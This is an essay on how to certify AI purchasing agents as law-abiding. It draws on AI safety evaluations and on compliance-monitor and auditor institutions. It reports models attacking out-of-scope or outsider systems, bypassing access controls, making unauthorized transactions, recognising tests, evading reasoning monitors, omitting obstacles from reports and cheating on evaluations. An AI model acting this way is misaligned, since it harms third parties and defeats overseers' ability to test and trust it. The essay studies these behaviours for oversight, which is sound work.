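OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to break into an authorized target and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI placed another copy of the string in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none of its runs.

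The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got the opposite ranking. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) put the models in difficult hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. They wrote 100 scenarios and did five runs of each one they used. Other AI models simulated the networks and the people, so no real system was at risk. The instructions listed the networks the model was allowed to attack, and the researchers counted how often it targeted outsiders instead.

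Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an unrelated open-source software project in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never tried in testing. Some runs ended before the model could get that far, so longer runs might have produced higher rates. AISI also tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios, so its result is weaker evidence of a low rate. After 50 runs without an attempt, for example, the certifier still couldn't rule out a rate of 6%.

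GPT-6 Astra was therefore much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting limits in one test and much worse in the other, although both teams had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. Both results could be right. OpenAI penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions in training, and wanted to know whether that training would also restrain the model around a planted system it had not encountered before. It apparently did, but the restraint seems not to have extended to strangers' software. OpenAI warns that observing no attacks doesn't establish that the model would respect every boundary in real use. Six days after publishing the tests, it expanded its account of their limitations.

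More trials would not have solved this problem. If OpenAI had run the test with the planted system three million times without seeing an attack, it could have set a very low upper limit on the rate of attacks against planted systems, but AISI could still have found its 29% result.

A certifier also has to think of the right situation before testing it. AISI built its test after an incident in July, when it was comparing two simulated networks using seven models, in what it counted as 122 runs. Some of the models acted against real people and organizations. In the worst case, according to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that others rely on, against people who had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI knew what to look for in GPT-6 Astra because other models had already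 done it. Help Net Security reports that AISI said finding failures no earlier model has shown is still an "urgent and open technical question". The purchasing agent's certifier will think of order splitting, because human buyers have long done it, but the agent may find a method that no buyer has tried.

### Instructions and permission

AISI's follow-up trials are more encouraging for someone who wants to certify safeguards. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios that had most often led GPT-6 Astra to attack outsiders and added one sentence to the instructions, stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. With so few runs, the remaining 8% rate is uncertain (95% confidence interval about 2% to 20%), but the reduction was still large. The county can measure the effect of its own instructions in the same way.

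The results on asking for permission are more worrying. In those ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked the operator to approve a specific action in 82% of runs. An automated reply always told it to go ahead using its best judgment. The model treated this as permission in 44% of runs, and sometimes attacked even after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automated. These scenarios were unusually likely to provoke attacks, so the percentages don't represent the model's average behavior. But the county's certificate depends on the agent sending doubtful orders to a lawyer and waiting for an answer, so a certifier should find out what the agent does when it gets an automated reply, such as an out-of-office message, from the lawyer's mailbox.

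### A release that OpenAI withheld

Test results are better evidence for disqualifying an agent than for clearing it, because a single run in which the agent splits an order shows that it can do so, while no number of clean runs can prove that it never will.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that sometimes went ahead without asking the user, in September 2026 after a bad result in internal safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to a concern that the safeguards AISI had switched off might not be enough for future models.

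OpenAI's decision resembles the refusal to certify Biomet's compliance program. It is evidence that test results can stop a release even when the developer loses money by waiting. But Biomet had an outside monitor, whereas OpenAI ran the tests, chose the limit and made the decision itself. To judge how strict OpenAI was, an outsider would need to know the failure rate and the rate it would have accepted.

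### Replaying real tasks

A certifier can invent fewer test scenarios by drawing them from real requests. OpenAI did this with 54,218 past tasks from employees who used Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the final turn and had GPT-6 Astra write a new final turn, while another model simulated the tools. An automated monitor then graded any misbehavior by severity.

Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at this level or above (0.063% of tasks), and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (0.135%). If the tasks were independent, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-6 Astra's rate would be roughly 0.043% to 0.088%. Neither model received a level 4 flag, which marks misbehavior that is part of a broader plan. By the rule of three, the true rate of level 4 flags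 on such tasks is probably below about 0.0055%.

One of the flagged cases resembles the conduct that worries the county. An employee asked the model to add test users to a workspace. When the model was denied access through the normal route, it opened an administrative connection and created the memberships directly in the database. A purchasing agent that looked for a way around the bidding limit would be making the same kind of mistake, although bypassing an access control at one's own company isn't necessarily illegal.

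OpenAI also tested the models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, where every task had a safe solution. GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized transactions in 6.8% of cases. The rate fell to 4.3% when OpenAI gave the model its confirmation policy, which lists actions, such as purchases, that may need the user's approval first. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same policy reduced the rate from 38.0% to 7.4%. A certifier who tested only the model would therefore have missed the safeguard that prevented most of GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorized transactions.

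The 4.3% and 0.063% rates don't predict how often the agent would break the law for the county, because OpenAI wrote the workplace tasks to provoke mistakes, while most of the coding tasks probably offered little temptation. The certifier needs both kinds of trial and an estimate of how often real purchases are tempting. Suppose an agent breaks the law in 4% of tempting purchases and 0.05% of ordinary ones. If one purchase in a hundred is tempting, the overall rate is about 0.09%. If one in ten is tempting, the rate is about 0.45%, five times as high, even though the agent and its test results are the same. The county can estimate the share of tempting purchases from its records, but a bad winter or a new foreman could change that share.

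Replays are also imperfect copies. When OpenAI asked a model to tell real trajectories from replayed ones, it mistook the GPT-6 Astra replay for the real one 42.6% of the time. The rate for a perfect copy would be 50%. Replaying only the final turn may miss a violation that builds up over several orders. OpenAI treats the results as an additional signal about risk inside the company, because outside customers use the model differently.

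### Agents that recognize a test

OpenAI searched the models' written reasoning in its replays for signs of test awareness. It found them in 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's trajectories and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The share was 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models doing real work.

This evaluation awareness doesn't seem to explain GPT-6 Astra's better record in the replays. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had voiced a suspicion, GPT-6 Astra still received about 57% fewer level 3 flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. But this comparison can exclude only suspicions that a model writes down, and OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

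*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than the earlier GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. Thezvi thinks it is safe to assume that, unless OpenAI changes course, later models will always detect when they are being tested. That goes well beyond the evidence, but when an agent doesn't mention being tested, a certifier can no longer assume it is unaware of the test.

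A small change to the rule of three shows what is at stake. Suppose the agent recognizes a fraction a of the trials and always behaves lawfully in them. Only the other (1 − a) × n trials are informative, so the limit becomes:

p ≈ 3 / ((1 − a) × n)

If the agent recognizes 9.6% of 3,000 clean trials as tests, the upper limit on its violation rate at work rises from 0.10% to 0.11%, which hardly matters. If it recognizes 90% of them, the limit is 1%. If it recognizes all of them, the trials set no limit. The agent is also more likely to recognize the trials the certifier most needs. For example, a trial in which a foreman, at midnight in a blizzard, threatens to complain to the department head looks more staged than one with a routine order for gravel.

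Hernandez Delgado worries about agents that behave well because they recognize a test, but recognizing a test can also make agents behave worse. Souly and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes noticed errors in the simulation and gave them as a reason to attack. A belief that nobody could get hurt may therefore explain some of the 29% and part of the increase over earlier models.

They give good reasons not to dismiss the result, however. Within a single run, the model often described the same target as real at one point and simulated at another, and it attacked some targets that it had called probably real. Some of the evidence it cited was false. For example, it claimed that a string must be fake because it had 63 characters, when it had the correct 64. Its doubts may have been an excuse for the attacks rather than their cause. Models had also already taken unsanctioned actions against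 real outsiders in July, when they had a live internet connection. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol took two of those actions.

Better simulations will help, but keeping them convincing is hard. AISI let its simulator go back and correct a mistake whenever the tested model noticed one. In an earlier AISI experiment, an agent in an isolated test environment worked out the organization's name and the identity of one of the people operating it, despite the precautions.

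The county could also hide invented orders among the real ones, much as stores use mystery shoppers. The agent would see its usual software and foreman, and the payment system would block any payment on the invented orders. Only the certifier would know which orders were invented. This would need the foreman's cooperation, and not every temptation could be tested safely, but the agent would have a much harder time recognizing the trials.

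### The tested version and the working version

Even a perfect test is evidence only about the configuration tested. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra without OpenAI's cyber safeguards to find out what the model would attempt. Customers use the model with those safeguards on, and AISI thinks they would probably have blocked much of the behavior. The 29% is therefore how often the model attempted the behavior, and the certifier also needs to know how many attempts would succeed.

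Testing the purchasing agent and the payment software separately can require far fewer trials than testing them together. Suppose the agent attempts no illegal purchase in 3,000 trials. The certifier then stages 3,000 illegal purchases, and the software blocks them all. By the rule of three, the agent attempts a violation in less than 0.1% of purchases, and the software lets through less than 0.1% of attempts. Each of these bounds has its own 5% risk of error. If the failures are independent, fewer than one purchase in a million would be a completed violation. Establishing that limit by testing the two together would take 3 million trials instead of 6,000.

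The weak point is the assumption that the agent and the payment software fail independently. If both treat four companies with the same owner as unrelated, the same mistake gets past both. The certifier should therefore spend part of the testing budget on cases that both could get wrong, including some that the agent devises.

A model or the way it is deployed can change soon after the test. OpenAI published its results for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. By September 29 it had added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model, and within a few months it had released a successor, announced in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. According to the passages that thezvi quotes, the successor did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI also found that the successor was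 less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and adjusted its refusals in response.

An update may leave an agent's average results unchanged while worsening a behavior that matters to the county. If a purchasing agent stops mentioning obstacles such as the bidding rule, its reviewer may miss the fact most likely to make them stop an illegal order. The certifier can't add version 5's trials without a violation to version 4's, because the combined limit on the violation rate would describe neither version. If the developer updates the agent eight times a year and each trial costs 50 cents, 3,000 trials per version would cost $12,000 a year and 3 million would cost $12 million. A county could afford the smaller program, especially if it shared the cost with others, but the larger one would make sense only for an agent with a great many customers.

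### Tests of whether agents break the law

Most of the tests described so far count unauthorized actions. A certificate of lawfulness requires a count of illegal actions, which few tests provide.

*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) measures whether agents violate European Union law when users make ordinary, harmless requests, so any illegality has to come from the agent. This is close to the snowstorm case, in which the foreman needs salt and never asks anyone to break the bidding rule. To make grading objective, the benchmark checks the values the agent enters when it uses a software tool, most of which are fixed text or a yes or no. More powerful models were not reliably more lawful, so a county can't count on solving the problem by buying the best model available.

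Objective grading limits what the benchmark covers. It leaves out tasks with several connected steps, and order splitting is illegal only because of how its steps are connected. A grader who looked at each of the four $22,500 orders separately would mark them all as lawful. The benchmark also covers only EU law, and its method of generating more user requests lowered their quality.

*Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) tests whether agents follow copyright law as they carry out tasks. It says that agent benchmarks generally measure whether the agent finished the job, and that none, as far as its authors know, systematically tests whether agents obey the law in real-world deployment. That claim is slightly overstated, given the EU benchmark of the previous October. But no existing test covers public purchasing, so the county's certifier would have to write most of the trials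 from scratch.

Legal knowledge is no longer the main obstacle. O'Keefe and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. But an agent that can explain the bidding rule may still break it. In AISI's test, GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked a target after concluding in its reasoning that the target was out of scope. The certifier should therefore grade the purchase the agent makes, and treat a correct legal explanation as weak evidence of how the agent will act.

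O'Keefe and colleagues also list several properties of a good benchmark, including realistic inputs, answers that stay correct over time, and protection against leaks. Leaks are a serious risk for a certificate because an agent trained on the county's trials may learn their answers without becoming more lawful. The certifier should keep the trials secret and replace them regularly. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the certifier's work, although the certifier could publish retired trials. The correct answers may also change, for example if the county raises its bidding limit from $25,000 to $40,000.

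Whether an act is a violation sometimes depends on what the agent had permission to do. According to OpenAI, in the July incident AISI meant to authorize attacks only inside the simulated network, but never explicitly told the agents how they could use the live internet. AISI considers this a possible cause. A strict grader would still mark an attack on an outsider as a violation, and that seems right. But the county will have cases that are harder to judge. If nobody told the agent who can declare an emergency, a purchase without bids might be the agent's fault or the county's.

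Graders can also miss violations. AISI used language models to grade its trials, and researchers refined the grading instructions and checked the results by hand. In a separate review of its cyber tests, AISI found cheating in all its capability evaluations. It reads transcripts manually to keep cheating from inflating its published scores, and claims only that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected. A certifier of lawful conduct should qualify its claims in the same way. To measure what the graders miss, the certifier could insert 100 known violations into the transcripts. If the graders find 80, then 3,000 trials with no violations found would support an upper limit of about 0.125% on the violation rate, instead of 0.1%.

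### What the certificate could put in numbers

The county's certificate could include many more numbers than a monitor's, but each number depends on at least one decision that testing can't settle.

| Part of the certificate | What the certifier could measure | What remains a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing illegal orders and shortcuts | Violations per trial, the upper limit, and the number of different situations | Whether the situations cover the county's real risks |
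| Carrying out lawful orders | The share of lawful orders the agent refused | How much delay the county should accept |
| Sending doubtful cases to a lawyer | How often the agent asked, and how often it waited for a real answer | Which cases are doubtful |
| Payment software | The share of staged violations that got through | Whether the agent could invent a method nobody staged |
| Logs | Mismatches between the log and actual payments in a random sample | Whether the reasons in the log are the real ones |
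| Evaluation awareness | The share of trials in which the agent voiced a suspicion | How often it suspected a test without revealing it |
| Legal scope | Nothing | Which laws to cover, and how strictly |

Suppose the certifier runs 3,000 trials based on 600 different past purchases and finds no violation. The certificate should give two upper limits on the true violation rate, 0.1% if all the trials are independent and 0.5% if the agent's conduct depends only on the situation. It should also include the share of violations that the graders missed when the certifier tested their grading, and the date of the agent's last change.

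A monitor still has a better idea of where to look for misconduct than the certifier of an AI agent does, because people have studied for centuries why employees pay bribes. A monitor who meets an ambitious sales manager with a large budget and a lazy supervisor, for example, can recognize the risk. The certifier can count an agent's failures far more precisely but is much less able to predict which situations will cause the next one. The choice of situations to test therefore matters more than the number of trials, and whoever chooses them strongly influences whether the agent passes.

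## Who pays the certifier and who can check the certificate

A certifier who chooses which situations to test and decides how many failures are reasonable can easily reach a convenient answer. Before relying on a certificate, the road department would want to know what the certifier stood to gain from signing it and whether anyone else could catch a mistake.

### What a monitor gains

The company under review pays the monitor and often proposes the candidates from whom prosecutors choose. A lawyer who wants more of this work therefore has to satisfy both sides, because companies may not propose someone known to be harsh and prosecutors may reject someone known to be lenient. Many monitors also work at law firms that defend companies, and those firms don't want to alarm future clients.

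Fees also tempt a monitor to prolong the work by refusing to certify or by holding more meetings. The two temptations don't cancel out, because a monitor could bill for three years of unnecessary meetings and then certify a mediocre program.

In June 2009, GAO reported that prosecutors and companies typically found monitor candidates through personal knowledge or recommendations from colleagues. By November, GAO had identified 42 people who had served as monitors under agreements going back to 1993. Twenty-three had worked for the Justice Department, eight of them in the office that oversaw the agreement they were monitoring. These former employees became monitors an average of 13 years after leaving the Department, although five did so within three years.

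Repeat appointments were uncommon, as 42 people held the 46 posts that had been filled. The hope of other work from companies probably influenced most monitors more than the hope of a second monitorship.

GAO also interviewed 13 companies that had been under a monitor. Five thought that having worked at the Justice Department, or having ties to someone there, could make a monitor less impartial, but none could name a case in which it had. Some companies wanted a monitor who had worked at the Department. GAO didn't examine whether former prosecutors certified more programs than other monitors did, which would matter more to someone relying on a certificate.

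Prosecutors followed Morford's rules in the four monitor selections they had completed since his memorandum, but they hadn't fully documented two of them. In one case the Deputy Attorney General gave approval by telephone, and officials had to ask the people on the call what had been decided. One of those people had since left the Department. The Department introduced a checklist in August 2009.

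### Complaints about monitors

Eight of the 13 companies had concerns about their monitors. One, which had settled over securities fraud, described 20 to 30 lawyers billing it each day and attending meetings unrelated to the settlement, including one about community service. Another company's monitor filed none of the required semiannual reports for two years, and catching up was very expensive for the company, which was small. The company said the monitor's first report was also full of errors.

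In a separate survey, also answered by 13 companies, monitors' hourly rates ranged from $290 to $895, and their total pay from $8,000 to $2.1 million a month. Nine of the companies considered the total reasonable. Both samples are small, and companies have an interest in complaining about costs. None of the complaints was that a monitor had been too lenient, but companies have no reason to complain about leniency.

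The Justice Department isn't a party to the contract between the company and the monitor. A senior official told GAO that if a monitor stopped writing reports, the Department couldn't compel the monitor to resume, even if the settlement required the reports. Companies had little power over monitors either. Of the 13 companies surveyed, seven had contracts with no provision for ending the monitor's appointment, and three had contracts that forbade the company to end it. One company accepted fees it considered too high because it didn't want to begin the monitorship with a quarrel.

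A company's limited ability to replace its monitor is unfair when the monitor is bad, but it also protects the public when the company wants to replace a strict one. An AI developer that hires an auditor voluntarily can usually choose a different firm the next year, so an auditor who refuses to certify may lose the client. A monitor who refuses may earn more, because the monitorship may be extended. AI auditors are therefore likely to face more pressure to be lenient than monitors do.

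### The Gujarat experiment

Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat were in a similar position. Many industrial plants had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator, and each plant chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. About half, chosen by lottery, were placed under new rules, and the rest stayed under the old ones.

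Under the new rules, plants no longer chose their auditors. Auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. According to the repeat measurements, 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if they had picked numbers that would pass.

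The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as a legal one. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come merely from using more honest people. The plants also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations. The largest reductions were at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

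The researchers changed several rules at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment might have done little if plants could still have bribed their auditors, and repeat checks might not have helped much if an auditor who passed them still lost the client.

### What carries over to monitors and AI auditors

Prosecutors could adopt parts of the Gujarat system. They already choose the monitor, and they could pick one at random from a panel of qualified people and pay that person from a fund that settling companies contribute to. But the panel might be small. GAO found that in three cases after the Morford memorandum, selecting a monitor had taken 15 months or was still unfinished after more than 17 months, because prosecutors couldn't find experienced candidates without conflicts of interest.

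Repeat checks would be harder to adopt. Staff in Gujarat could take a second reading from the same chimney, but no instrument measures reasonableness. If a second monitor would have refused to certify a program, that wouldn't show that the first had been dishonest. The second monitor could reliably check only the facts behind the judgment, for example by drawing the same 200 payments and counting the missing approvals.

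A repeat check is much easier with an AI agent if the developer keeps a copy of the version tested. Suppose a certifier reports 3,000 trials of the purchasing agent without a violation, and a second certifier reruns a random 300 of them and finds six violations. If the true violation rate were 0.1%, the upper limit supported by 3,000 clean trials, the chance of finding six or more would be less than one in a million. Either the first certifier misreported the results, or the two tested different versions or graded them differently, and the records should show which. At 50 cents a trial, the rerun would cost $150 plus the lawyers' time.

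The rerun wouldn't reveal a biased choice of scenarios, which is the easiest way for a certifier to help a client without lying. The certifier could leave out every scenario in which a foreman applies pressure and report the other results accurately. The second certifier should therefore also write some new scenarios.

Repeat checks deter false certificates only if exposure brings a penalty. Suppose an auditor expects a lenient report to bring in $50,000 of repeat business. If other auditors recheck one report in five and catch 80% of the false reports they recheck, a false report has a 16% chance of exposure, and a penalty above $312,500 would make lying unprofitable on average. If the chance of exposure is 1%, the penalty would have to be more than $5 million.

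The fall in pollution may be the hardest result to reproduce, because Gujarat's regulator read the audit reports and could close plants. Even an honest report from an AI auditor may change nothing if only the developer sees it.

### The HSBC report

Outsiders can rarely check a monitor's certificate, because they can't read the report behind it. HSBC's case tested whether a court could make such a report public. The bank's 2012 deferred prosecution agreement, over failures to prevent money laundering and sanctions violations, was filed in a federal court in Brooklyn, and the judge had the monitor's report filed there too. An HSBC customer with a mortgage complaint asked to see the report, and in 2016 the judge ordered a redacted version released.

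In July 2017 the federal Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed that order in *United States v. HSBC Bank USA*. The public has a right to see documents that help a court do its work, but the appeals court held that the judge had no continuing role in supervising the agreement unless someone showed that prosecutors had acted improperly. The monitor's report therefore wasn't such a document, even though it was in the court's files.

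This generally makes litigation an unpromising way to make monitors' reports public. Courts of appeals have overwhelmingly rejected trial judges' attempts to intervene in such agreements, as Veronica Root Martinez explains in Duke Law's *Scholarship Spotlight* (2023).

### Martinez's public report

In a 2023 Harvard Law Review article, Martinez proposes that every monitor write a second, much shorter report for the public when the monitorship ends. It would name the monitor, describe what the monitor and the company had done, and explain whether the public should trust the company. The monitor would attest that the report was true, and both the company and the agency that ordered the monitorship would post it online. Martinez would prefer that Congress pass a law requiring this but thinks that unlikely, so she suggests a disclosure rule from the SEC and a policy from the Office of Management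 and Budget, which oversees federal agencies.

The main argument for keeping monitors' reports secret is that secrecy encourages people to be candid. An employee who expects to see his words in a newspaper may not tell the monitor about a suspicious payment. Companies also want to protect trade secrets and customers' information, and they fear that plaintiffs will use a monitor's findings against them. Others argue that the public doesn't need the reports because the government has read them on its behalf.

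Because of the first argument, Martinez does not ask for the existing reports to be made public. If they were, she expects that monitors would change them or replace them with spoken briefings, leaving even prosecutors with less in writing. Her short report avoids most of this problem because it can leave out employees' names and still disclose, for example, that the monitor tested 200 payments, found six without approval and certified the program.

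Publication could still make monitors more lenient. A published refusal to certify might lower the company's share price and bring lawsuits, so the company would fight harder to prevent it than a private refusal, and a monitor who is unsure might sign to avoid the dispute. Researchers could look for this effect if some agencies adopted the proposal before others.

Volkswagen's settlement required its monitor's reports to be public, and they appeared on a website. Martinez found them longer than she would like. They show that a large monitorship can be completed when its reports are published, but not whether employees would have told the monitor more if the reports had been confidential.

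For an AI agent, the argument that confidentiality encourages candor applies to interviews with the developer's staff but not to trials, because an agent can't withhold trust from a certifier for publishing its failure rate. The certifier can keep the current scenarios secret and still publish the number of trials, the results and the decision.

### California's register of AI auditors

California's AB 1405 contains the most detailed rules so far on who may audit AI systems. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering with the state, according to the enacted text (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Under an executive order, the register will open earlier, in 2027 (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, 2026).

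CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the law's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said industry couldn't be expected to "simply grade its own homework". Under her law, however, companies may choose and pay their auditors. Reasonable pay for an audit is not in itself a conflict of interest under the law, which has no provision for random assignment of auditors, a central fund to pay them, or routine repeat checks.

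It does rule out some of the worst conflicts of interest. An auditor may not review controls it designed or operated, or have a business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Someone who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit while working for the company must wait 12 months before auditing it.

It is easier to move from the auditor to the audited company than the other way. Earlier drafts of the law barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an engineer could finish an audit of the purchasing agent on Friday and accept a job from its developer on Monday. Ericsson, by contrast, had to promise not to hire its monitor for at least two years.

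The auditor gives the report to the audited company, and the law doesn't require either of them to publish it. The report must include the evidence for its results and any important gaps in what the auditor was allowed to see, so a county that obtained the full report could learn, for example, that the developer had withheld its training records. But to get the report, the county would have to make it a condition of buying the agent.

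A developer could also hire several auditors and show the county only the most favorable report. If each auditor has an independent 30% chance of passing an unsound agent, the chance that at least one of three will pass it is about 66%.

The auditor signs a statement that the audit followed the law's requirements. This is a narrower claim than a monitor's certification that a program is reasonably designed and implemented. Auditors who break the rules may lose their registration and be referred to the Attorney General, after notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. The law sets no fine of its own, and an honest audit that reaches the wrong conclusion isn't a violation.

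Few people would be in a position to report a bad audit. The developer is happy with a favorable report and the public may never see it, so any warning would mostly have to come from the auditor's employees. The law protects them if they reasonably believe the auditor is breaking the law's rules and report this to the authorities. Licensed accountants can meet the law's standards by following those of their profession, and the state's Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them.

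The state may hesitate to remove one of the few firms able to test advanced agents, even when it has good evidence against it. The Arthur Andersen case made prosecutors similarly cautious. The accounting firm collapsed after it was convicted of destroying records related to Enron. GAO notes that thousands of people lost their jobs and that the Supreme Court later overturned the conviction.

### The White House accord

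On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to have internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results.

The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This resembles the "implemented" part of the monitor's standard but leaves out the "designed" part. If a developer intends its payment control to stop single orders above $25,000, and the control always does so, it operates as intended even if four orders of $22,500 pass through it. A monitor's certificate at least requires someone to consider whether the control was reasonably designed.

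The accord sets no common testing method and does not provide for a government-appointed auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports. The signatories plan to meet to develop standards. On December 3 they agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, but they have until January 31, 2027, to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place. A company could therefore hire an auditor before settling the standards for the controls that the auditor will check.

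| | Justice Department monitor | Auditor under AB 1405 | Auditor under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses? | Prosecutors, often from the company's list | The company | The company |
| Who pays? | The company | The company | The company |
| Who sees the report? | The company and prosecutors | The company, unless it shares the report or the state investigates | A committee of the company's board |
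| What follows a false certificate? | Possible criminal charges for a deliberate lie | Possible removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General | No penalty under the accord |

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and that Trump called it "morally binding". Existing laws still apply. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, might investigate a company that misled customers about its auditor's findings. It is already investigating several AI companies for possibly unfair or deceptive practices.

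Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules for auditing. Her criticism in Fortune is still a good one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties before they start, explain their methods and submit to independent quality reviews. These measures would help a reader judge an audit, but the company would still choose and pay the auditor.

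The accord could also gain legal weight its signatories didn't give it. Voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that never signed them, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). If courts came to treat an external audit as a sign of reasonable care, a favorable report would be worth more to a developer, who would then have more reason to hire an auditor likely to write one.

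### A certifier the developer doesn't choose

The county can set conditions when it buys the agent, without waiting for a better law. Fifty counties that use similar agents could pay into a common fund and have a purchasing association choose the certifier at random from a list of qualified firms. The association would pay a fixed fee, whatever the result, and have a second firm repeat a tenth of the work. It would register each review before the work began and publish the outcome, so a developer couldn't hide a certifier's refusal to certify.

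This would remove the developer's control over the certifier, but other pressures would remain. County officials who had already bought the agent and dismissed their purchasing clerks might want a favorable certificate as much as the developer did, and the association answers to those officials. The developer would still decide how much of its training to reveal. A lottery could also pick an honest firm that was not very good at the job, and because so few firms have experience testing agents for lawfulness, the first list might be very short.
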